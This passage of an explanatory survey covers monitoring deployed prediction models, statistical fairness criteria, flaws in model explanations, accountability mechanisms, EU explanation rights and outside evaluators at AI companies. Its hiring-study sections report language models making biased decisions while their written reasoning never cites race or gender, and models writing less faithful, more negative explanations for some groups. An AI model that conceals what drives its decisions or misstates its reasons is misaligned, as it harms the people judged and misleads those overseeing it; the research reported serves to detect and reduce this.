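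Monitoring is harder when people act on a model's predictions. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that a useful model can appear to get worse. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would die without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and save 15 of the 30. The records then contain 15 deaths among the flagged patients, so the share of correct alerts seems to have fallen from 30% to 15%, although the model has not changed. As with the asthma patients, effective treatment has changed the recorded outcomes.

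Ansari and colleagues propose adding back the deaths that the alerts prevented:

corrected share = observed share + (deaths prevented ÷ number of alerts) = 15% + 15/100 = 30%

Nobody can observe a prevented death, so the correction estimates the number of prevented deaths from how effective the treatment is and how much more often doctors give it once the model is in use. The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires data on everything that influences both who gets treated and who dies. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it would not apply directly to a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

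Alerts can also make a model look better. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help create the case it had predicted. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals introduced the new version, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing doctors its scores.

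A silent test measures only how well a model predicts. To find out whether alerts help patients, researchers have to compare patient outcomes with and without alerts. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to make this comparison, and they call for research on whether the model reduces deaths.

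## Fairness and what explanations can show

A model can perform well overall and still treat some people worse than others without justification. Many researchers hope that explanations will expose such treatment, whether they consider fairness part of interpretability or one of its purposes. But people first have to agree on what fair treatment is, and the common statistical criteria usually cannot all be met at once.

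### Three criteria for one lender

Suppose a lender wants to know whether it treats two groups of applicants, A and B, fairly. It could use any of three criteria:

- Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates require it to refuse the same share of the people who would repay, and to approve the same share of the people who would default.
- Equal predictive value requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group.

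In a hypothetical example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 800 would repay, compared with 500 in group B. In both groups, the lender approves 90% of the people who would repay, and 90% of the applicants it approves do repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved, would default | 80 | 50 |
| Refused, would repay | 80 | 50 |
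| Refused, would default | 120 | 450 |
| Share approved | 80% | 50% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Share of repayers refused | 10% | 10% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 40% | 10% |

The lender achieves equal predictive value but not demographic parity. Its error rates also differ, because a person who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

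Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this conflict follows from arithmetic. For any yes-or-no decision,

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the loan case, the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, and *p* is the share of applicants who would repay. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of applicants who would repay but whom the lender refuses, out of all applicants who would repay.

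To see why the identity holds, take *N* applicants. The lender approves *pN*(1 − FNR) people who repay. For each of them, it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV people who default. Multiplying the two gives the number of approved defaulters, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would default gives the false positive rate:

- Group A: 0.8/0.2 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 40%
- Group B: 0.5/0.5 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 10%

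If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model never approves a defaulter. In that case PPV is 100% and both false positive rates are zero. Even a perfect model would fail demographic parity here, because it would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B.

The lender could satisfy a different criterion, but it would then do worse on the others. If it raised the false positive rate in group B to 40%, it would approve 200 defaulters along with the 450 repayers, and only 69% of its approved borrowers in that group would repay. If it approved 800 people in group B to achieve demographic parity, at most 500 of them, or 62.5%, would repay.

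The dispute over COMPAS, a model US courts use to predict rearrest, involved the same conflict. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants in one county supports both statements. Among them, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and FNR had been the same for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

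### Choosing a criterion

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one." Which criterion matters depends partly on what a decision does to people. She considers a policy that gives everyone with a high-risk rating the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then

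(maximum sentence − minimum sentence) × difference in false positive rates

If a low-risk rating led to a one-year sentence and a high-risk rating to three years, and the false positive rates were 40% for one group and 20% for another, people in the first group who would not reoffend would serve almost five months longer on average than their counterparts in the second. Unequal error rates are a serious objection to that policy. They would mean something different if a high-risk rating led to extra support, as some risk scores are meant to do.

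An explanation cannot show which fairness criterion should hold. The sum behind the applicant's score of 57 is the same whichever criterion the lender adopts. The law may not settle the matter either. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) find in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the act directs developers to avoid discriminatory effects but does not specify how to measure fairness.

Some fairness criteria are easier to check than others. A lender can calculate approval rates and predictive value from its own records, but it can only estimate its error rates, because it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

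### The argument for looking inside the model

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found seven kinds of claims about how explanations promote fairness. The broadest is that explanations help to achieve fairness in some unspecified sense. Three others are that explanations help people measure unfairness under a formal criterion, trace its sources or reduce it. The last three are that explanations inform people's views of whether a model is fair, make those views more favorable, or help people build their own ideas of fairness into a model.

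Deck and colleagues conclude that many of these claims are vague, give no moral reason for the kind of fairness they concern, or overstate what explanation methods can do. They also question whether making people feel that a model is fair is a good aim, citing evidence that this feeling depends mainly on whether the person got a favorable outcome. Their search for articles began in 2022, so the survey includes little about explanations written by language models.

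A common argument in this literature is roughly that an explanation reveals whether a model is fair, because it shows which inputs the model uses and because a model is fair if and only if it does not use a protected trait, such as race or sex.

The argument works well in the simplest case. If the loan formula subtracted five points from women's scores, anyone who read it would notice. With an opaque model, the explanation would also have to be faithful to the model, which is hard to establish. An explanation is also directly relevant when people object to the reason for a decision rather than its results. An applicant might think it wrong for a lender to judge anyone by their postcode, even if the error rates were equal across groups.

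Most of the difficulties concern the assumption that a model is fair if it does not use the protected trait and unfair if it does.

### Inputs that stand in for a protected trait

Other inputs can carry information about a trait even if the model is never given that trait directly. If most residents of one postcode belong to an ethnic minority, a lender that subtracts points for living there will lower the scores of many minority applicants without any data on ethnicity. A correct explanation would name the postcode, but a reader would have to know who lives there to see the problem.

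A single input suspected of revealing a protected trait is fairly easy to investigate, but it is harder when several ordinary inputs reveal the trait only in combination. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that a readable model lets people see exactly how it uses such inputs, but not how the inputs relate to the protected trait. Finding that relationship requires data on which people belong to which group. Deck and colleagues add that a low attribution for a protected trait does not guarantee demographic parity, partly because popular attribution methods do not account for correlations between the trait and other inputs.

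Removing names from applications may do little to reduce bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymized resumes designed for Singapore. The models used languages to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities to infer gender. Resumes whose cues suggested Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those whose cues suggested Malay and Indian women. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce the bias and may have increased it in some models.

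Showing that an input influences a model's decisions does not show that using it is unfair. In a hiring test by Arcuschin and colleagues, the language model QwQ-32B chose applicants with better Spanish four percentage points more often, usually without citing this as a reason. Spanish could be useful in the job, or it could stand in for ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only a systematic shift in decisions, and leave it to a separate review to judge whether a shift is inappropriate.

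### Unequal effects and useful differences

A model can have very different effects on two groups even if nobody uses its inputs to identify the groups. An applicant with one missed payment needs an income of 44 thousand to reach the loan formula's cut-off of 60. If 80% of such applicants in group A earn that much, but only 55% in group B do, the lender will approve them at those rates. An explanation of each refusal would correctly cite income.

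Whether this is unfair depends on more than the formula. One person might accept the difference because people with lower incomes have more trouble repaying, while another might object that group B earns less because employers discriminate against it, so the lender is adding to its disadvantage. Deck and colleagues note that researchers who treat ignoring a trait as fair often assume, without saying so, that differences between groups result from personal choices.

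A model can also be unfair because it ignores the trait. Deck and colleagues give the example of test scores that predict success at college. Wealthier students can pay for preparation and retake the test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that accounts for group membership could predict more accurately for disadvantaged students.

Something similar could happen in lending. Suppose missed payments in group B often come from a billing system that records payments late. A missed payment in that group would then be weaker evidence that the borrower will default, and subtracting two points for it would be too much. A separate weight for group B could correct the error, but an auditor checking only for use of a protected trait would flag the corrected model and pass the original. The law may bar lenders from making this correction, but the example shows why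 the presence of a trait in an explanation is weak evidence of unfairness.

### A model that predicts the wrong thing

A model's inputs can all be reasonable while its target, the outcome that developers train it to predict, is a poor measure of what matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for a program offering extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The model used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's costs, and its developers had excluded race from the inputs.

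Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their actual health and costs. At the score where the program automatically selected patients, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. But the two groups had similar costs at any score. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

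The model predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and white patients, but it underestimated the needs of Black patients. The health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination made it harder for Black patients to get care. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore reproduce this difference in spending.

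The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A correct explanation of a patient's score might have listed diagnoses, medications and past costs, none of which would look suspicious. Obermeyer and colleagues found the unequal treatment by comparing scores with patients' health, and they could work out the cause because they knew what the model was trained to predict. They note that outsiders rarely have this much information about a commercial model. Their study supports transparency about how developers build models, but it gives little reason to rely on explanations of individual outputs.

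They also trained three new models, each with a different target. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The choice of target made much less difference to how well the models identified patients with high costs or many conditions, so an overall test of performance could easily have missed the problem.

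Doctors reviewed many of the original model's suggestions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the model's target reduced the bias much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

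Other models predict targets with similar problems. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing models that predict recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. The same problem complicates the COMPAS dispute, because the 51% and 39% in Chouldechova's calculation may not measure actual reoffending equally well. In lending, a model that predicted profit instead of repayment could favor a group simply because its members paid more in fees.

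### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An explanation that could reveal unfairness may still be less faithful for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this with four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They measured fidelity, meaning how well a simple explanation model reproduces the opaque model's outputs.

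The largest gaps came from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to an opaque model's outputs near one person's inputs. When LIME explained a neural network trained on the bar exam data, its accuracy at reproducing the network's outputs was 21 percentage points below the overall average for the worst-served racial group. On the income data, the gap between men and women was also about 21 points. The gaps on the intensive care and reoffending data were below 3 points.

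SHAP showed no gap between groups when it used every input, because its attributions then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, which suggests that simpler explanations can be less equitable. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

These gaps can mislead someone who uses an explanation to check for demographic parity. Suppose a lender's ensemble approves 70% of group A and 60% of group B, while a small tree that imitates it approves 70% and 68%. Someone reading the tree would see a gap of 2 points, when the ensemble's gap is 10. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this discrepancy always equals the difference between the explanation model's average errors for the two groups, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong refusals as negative. Here the average errors are 0 points for group A and 8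 for group B, so the tree understates the gap by 8 points.

The researchers reduced some of the gaps but could not eliminate them. When LIME explained neural networks, giving more weight to cases it had got wrong helped on three of the four datasets. Training explanation trees on equal numbers from each group generally made little difference. Gaps also remained after the researchers retrained two of the neural networks to be closer to demographic parity. In a simulation, larger gaps led to less equal decisions, but they did not test this with people. Separately, Deck and colleagues warn that someone can select explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

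Putting an explanation into words can introduce further differences. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) asked five language models to turn SHAP attributions into explanations for people who had received an unfavorable decision, such as a refused loan. They used 100 cases from each of four datasets. For each case, they told the language model the person's protected trait, withheld it, or replaced it with a different one.

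Some explanations were less faithful for one group because the language models made plausible but false statements about input values that were more common in that group. This happened even when the models were not given the trait. When they were given it, they explained less to some historically disadvantaged groups or described them more negatively. Using the most faithful language model removed the first problem, and withholding the trait mostly removed the second, but neither was enough alone. A lender could therefore start with a fair decision and an accurate attribution and still send worse refusal letters to some groups.

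The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that researchers should treat unequal explanations as a separate problem from unequal outcomes. That seems right in the loan case, because an applicant given a misleading explanation has less chance of contesting a refusal, whether or not the refusal was fair.

### Written reasoning and internal edits in hiring

Researchers can use hiring experiments to compare two ways of dealing with bias in language models, reading a model's reasoning and changing its internal calculations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide which applicants to interview. They gave each model resumes that differed only in names suggesting a Black or white, male or female applicant, and instructed it not to discriminate.

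In a simple setting, the instructions worked and the models showed little bias. Biases appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then favored Black over white applicants and women over men by up to 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and white applicants grew from about 2 points to 11.

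The written reasoning revealed none of this. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had another language model review it, but found no case in which a biased model cited race or gender. They also looked at 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned the applicant's race or gender. Asking models to reason before answering removed the racial bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the researchers added the top-10% instruction.

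Arcuschin and colleagues later reused resumes from this study and found shifts of about 3 to 5 points in the same direction. In many of their tests, though, the reasoning did mention race or gender as a consideration, if only to dismiss it. Still, reasoning that doesn't mention a trait is poor evidence that the trait had no influence.

Karvonen and Marks then edited four models whose weights are public. As a model reads a resume, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. During each hiring decision, they moved the activations to a neutral point along these directions:

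*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original list of activations, *u* is the direction, *v* · *u* is how far the activations lie along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If a resume had a value of 1.1 along the race direction and the midpoint was 0.3, the edit would subtract 0.8 along that direction and leave everything else unchanged.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It did little harm to the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

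The edit also worked when the only cue to an applicant's race was a link to a college. Models favored applicants with links to Howard University or Morehouse College, which have historically served Black students, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. Removing the race direction, which the researchers had found using separate, artificial texts, greatly reduced this preference. The preference alone would not prove that the models had inferred race, because a college can also suggest prestige or a region. The effect of the edit is good evidence that race was at least part of the cause, and nobody could have obtained that evidence by reading the models' reasoning.

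Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias by changing the names and comparing decisions, which an employer can do without access to a model's weights. Work on the models' internals helped to explain and reduce the bias. The edit requires access to the weights, and it removes only traits that someone has thought to look for. The study covered two racial groups and two genders, and its scenarios usually lacked a detailed job description.

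## Accountability and who must answer

A lender could publish its formula, explain every score and test its model for unequal treatment without having to answer to anyone. Accountability is a relation between two parties, which the political scientist Mark Bovens calls an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. When an applicant disputes a loan refusal, the lender is the actor, and the forum might be an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

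### The stages of accountability

Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, uses this definition to examine public bodies that make decisions with the help of AI. She follows Bovens in dividing accountability into three stages, which an ombudsman could apply to the applicant who scored 57:

- Information: the lender hands over the formula, the cut-off, the figures it had on record and the names of the people involved.
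- Explanation or justification: the lender gives reasons for its conduct, and the ombudsman questions them. Why is the cut-off 60, and did anyone check the payment record?
- Consequences: the ombudsman judges the lender's conduct and can order it to reconsider the application or compensate the applicant.

The explanation "40 + 25 − 8 = 57, and we require 60" supplies only part of this. It shows the applicant how the lender reached the score, but it doesn't justify the cut-off, establish that the applicant missed four payments, or give anyone the power to reverse the refusal.

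A powerful forum can still lack information. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence of six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. The trial judge had referred to a COMPAS score at sentencing, although neither the judge nor the defendant could find out how its developer calculated it. Busuioc argues that people cannot effectively challenge a score without knowing what it is based on, and that public bodies should not use secret or unreadable models for high-stakes decisions.

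She assigns responsibility to people and organizations, never to the model. Managers who buy a system must choose one that lets their staff give reasons, and staff who rely on its output remain responsible for their decisions. When a model only advises a person, the forum also has to ask what that person did with the advice, because an ombudsman, for example, cannot learn from an explanation of the score whether the loan officer considered anything else.

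### Turning aspirations into duties

Williams and colleagues argue that accountability makes aspirations such as transparency and explainability enforceable, because a duty to be transparent has little effect if nobody has to answer for breaking it. They recommend asking six questions: why people want accountability in a given case, how they will achieve it, who is accountable, to whom, for what, and by what measure. They start with the purpose because it shapes the other answers.

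They also distinguish information that an organization must provide unprompted ("push") from information that others can demand ("pull"). The difference matters because a lender that chooses what to disclose may leave out anything embarrassing. The table applies three of the mechanisms they discuss to a refusal caused by a wrong payment record.

| | Law | Internal management | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
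| Purpose | Compensate the applicant | Find and fix the cause | Help borrowers choose a lender |
| Who answers to whom | The lender to the applicant, in court | Records staff to their managers | The lender to consumers |
| For what | Breach of a legal duty | A failed check | Quality of service |
| By what measure | The law | Internal rules | Consumer choice |
| Push | Reasons for the refusal | An incident report | Published error rates |
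| Pull | Documents the court orders the lender to disclose | Logs the managers ask for | Answers to a journalist's questions |

"Be transparent" therefore means something different in each column. Published error rates might help someone choose a lender but would not help this applicant win in court. Williams and colleagues do not rank the purposes, and they regard any ranking as a moral, economic or political choice. Their scheme helps people write specific duties once they have made that choice, but it is a conceptual proposal with no test of how well such duties work.

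Settling who is accountable can also keep the wrong person from being blamed. Williams and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone," in which a person working with a complex automated system takes the blame when the system fails. The employee who communicates the refusal could easily be blamed this way, even though other people set the formula and the cut-off.

### Proving that the lender followed its rule

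Lenders can have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting customers' data or preventing applicants from gaming the formula. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Even experts struggle to predict a program's behavior from its code, and a person who has read the code may still not know whether the organization used it in their case.

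Kroll and colleagues propose that organizations prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that they decided every case under an announced set of rules and applied those rules consistently. The lender can fix its rule in advance without revealing it by using a cryptographic commitment, which Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares to a sealed envelope. For the loan formula, it could work like this:

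1. Before taking applications, the lender puts its rule in a file: the parameters 40, 0.5 and −2 and the cut-off of 60. It adds a long random number and keeps both secret.
2. The lender runs the file and the number through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any data into a short string of characters. It publishes the string:

   commitment = hash(rule, random number)

3. Outsiders cannot work back from the string to the rule. Without the random number, they could guess likely rules and check whether any of them produced the published string.
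4. The lender cannot secretly change the rule later, because finding a different file that produces the same string would take an impractical amount of computing.
5. After a complaint, the lender gives an examiner the rule and the random number. The examiner recalculates the string, confirms that it matches the published one, and reruns the decision.

The examiner learns the rule in the last step. The lender could avoid even this by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that the rule in the lender's published commitment refuses an applicant with an income of 50 thousand and four missed payments. The applicant's software could check the proof without learning any of the parameters. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) apply the same idea to mechanisms, the rules that turn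 people's choices into an outcome, as in an auction. They show how someone can commit to any such mechanism and run it without disclosing it or using an intermediary, while participants can still verify the outcome.

An organization could also prove facts about all of its decisions, such as that its credit rule ignores race. The short summary *accountable algorithms* (2016) advises policymakers to think in terms of "invariants," facts about a system that hold for every input. Overseers would decide which of these facts they need to know and make sure the system's design lets them find out. Kroll and colleagues stress that designers should plan for this from the start, because tools added to a finished system are much less powerful.

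Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. A lender could prove that it subtracted 20 points from everyone in a certain postcode, as its rule required. That proof would help an applicant who suspects that someone broke the rule, but it would do little for one who thinks the rule is unreasonable. The second applicant needs reasons for the rule, of the kind Busuioc wants public bodies to give.

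### Changing the next decision or the last one

An applicant who receives a counterfactual explanation, such as "an income of 56 thousand would have been enough," might use it to plan a new application or to challenge the refusal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call these aims recourse and contestability. An applicant seeking recourse hopes for a better decision in the future. Contestability concerns a decision already made, and they define it as providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

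Recourse assumes that the applicant and the lender cooperate. The applicant accepts the refusal as sound, and the lender suggests how to do better. Contesting a decision is adversarial, and the lender may have an interest in hiding its mistake. Recourse also needs counterfactuals about things the applicant can change, such as income, whereas a discrimination complaint usually needs counterfactuals about traits that are hard to change, such as race or age.

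Checking for discrimination can require testing many counterfactuals. A hiring model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Someone who checked each trait separately would miss this. With *n* yes-or-no traits, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 3 for two traits and 1,023 for ten.

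People may also receive a useful counterfactual without recognizing that it is useful. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he would not be if he ate differently. The pattern is generally reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. He needs some medical knowledge to make that argument.

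Errors in data or computation raise a different problem. Huang and Grote describe a bank that refuses a mortgage because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The ratio is wrong because of a clerical error, outdated data or a faulty formula. If the bank told her what ratio would have been enough, she could calculate that hers was already low enough. But many other counterfactuals are equally true, and nothing ensures that the bank will give her this one. A bank could even practice "explanation hacking," choosing whichever true explanation suits its interests. Huang and Grote think it would be much easier to ask applicants to confirm that their records are correct.

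For other grounds of complaint, they propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. This takes the choice of counterfactual away from the lender and lets applicants use what they know about themselves. Case workers with legal and statistical knowledge would help them decide what to ask.

The number of questions has to be limited because the answers can reveal private data or the model itself. Someone who knew that the loan model was a weighted sum could reconstruct it from just three scores:

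- No income and no missed payments: 40
- An income of 10 thousand and no missed payments: 45
- No income and one missed payment: 38

Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is tolerable, and they have not tested how often people would find errors this way. They also consider only fully automated decisions. If a loan officer had the final say, the applicant would also need to know how the officer used the score.

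### Two errors behind the same refusal

Suppose the applicant missed only two payments, and the lender recorded the other two in error. The correct score is 40 + 25 − 4 = 61, so the lender should have approved the loan. Alternatively, suppose the record correctly shows two missed payments, but a software fault subtracts four points for each instead of two. The score is again 40 + 25 − 8 = 57. The table shows which kinds of information would reveal that something had gone wrong.

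| What the applicant gets | Record wrongly shows four missed payments | Record is correct, but software subtracts too much |
|---|---|---|
| "An income of 56 thousand would have been enough" | Reveals nothing | Reveals nothing |
| A counterfactual about missed payments | "Two would have been enough" reveals the error | "One would have been enough" reveals nothing |
| The answer to a query with the applicant's true details | Approval reveals the error | Another refusal reveals nothing |
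| The figures on record | Reveal the error | Reveal nothing |
| The formula and cut-off | The applicant calculates 61 and sees a problem | The applicant calculates 61 and sees a problem |
| A zero-knowledge proof of the refusal | Reveals the error, because the statement mentions four missed payments | The lender cannot produce a valid proof |

A tool built for recourse would probably leave out the counterfactual about missed payments, which is the one that reveals the recording error. Repeated queries can reveal the error, but only if the applicant thinks to enter their own details. Printing the two recorded figures on the refusal letter would reveal it more easily.

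The applicant cannot detect the software fault from queries or the recorded figures, because each query runs through the same faulty software. The applicant would need the formula, or a proof that the lender had followed the rule it committed to. No valid proof could exist here, because that rule approves an applicant with two missed payments.

### Rights to an explanation in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, would help with the recording error. Article 15 lets the applicant get a copy of the data the lender holds about them, and Article 16 lets them demand that the lender correct any mistakes. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

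Article 22 restricts those decisions, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can still automate such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract or the applicant explicitly consents. The lender must then let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Busuioc objected in 2020 that these protections miss most high-stakes decisions, because a person usually makes them with a model's help. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

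In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the court explained what applicants can demand. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company might meet the requirement by stating how far different personal data would have changed the result.

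That suggestion in effect accepts a kind of counterfactual. A lender might therefore satisfy the court by telling the applicant that an income of 56 thousand would have been enough, which would reveal neither of the two errors. Applicants would be wise to request their data as well as an explanation.

The ruling also requires a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides what the customer may see.

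Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses the act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right covers some cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A formula as simple as the lender's might also fall outside the act's definition of an AI system.

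Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. However, EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the act's main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps its earlier date, but the postponed rules include the one that classifies these systems as high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

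### Evaluators inside AI companies

The right in Article 86 is a claim against the organization that uses an AI system, not the company that developed it. In autumn 2026, two leading developers began giving outside evaluators access to some of their internal work. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it is doing this because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions with what evidence they can share.

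Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Two of the four have described their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

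| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration and staff | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Limited by agreed rules; covers training, evaluations and internal use of models | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected evaluations; not employee-like |
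| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work | Controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but points out that they have less access than employees. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have the same level of access.

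A developer's right to redact can limit what readers are able to check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment about it.

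Under earlier terms, Anthropic had more control over publication but used it less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let the company veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from its internal risk report, so they had seen much less that the company might want to keep secret.

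These arrangements provide information and a chance to ask questions, but little means of imposing consequences. Transluce's published terms give it no power to penalize OpenAI or delay a model. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense. It will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and can hear disputes about access. Outsiders will see only the published version, so they will have difficulty judging whether the committee responded adequately to what it learned.

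## Where the properties conflict

Improving one property of a model can make another worse. Sometimes this follows from mathematics, as with the fairness criteria that a lender usually cannot meet all at once. Other conflicts are tendencies that vary with the data, or result from how companies currently train and sell models. Companies can change how they train and sell models, but they can avoid a mathematical conflict only by giving up one of the theorem's assumptions.

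### Simplicity and accuracy

A flexible model can fit past records at least as well as any simpler model it can imitate. Suppose missed payments predict default only among people who earn less than 40 thousand. The loan formula is a weighted sum and cannot represent this pattern, so a lender that insisted on one would lose accuracy. An ensemble of several hundred trees can represent the pattern, but so can a single tree with two questions. The lender could therefore require a readable model without losing accuracy.

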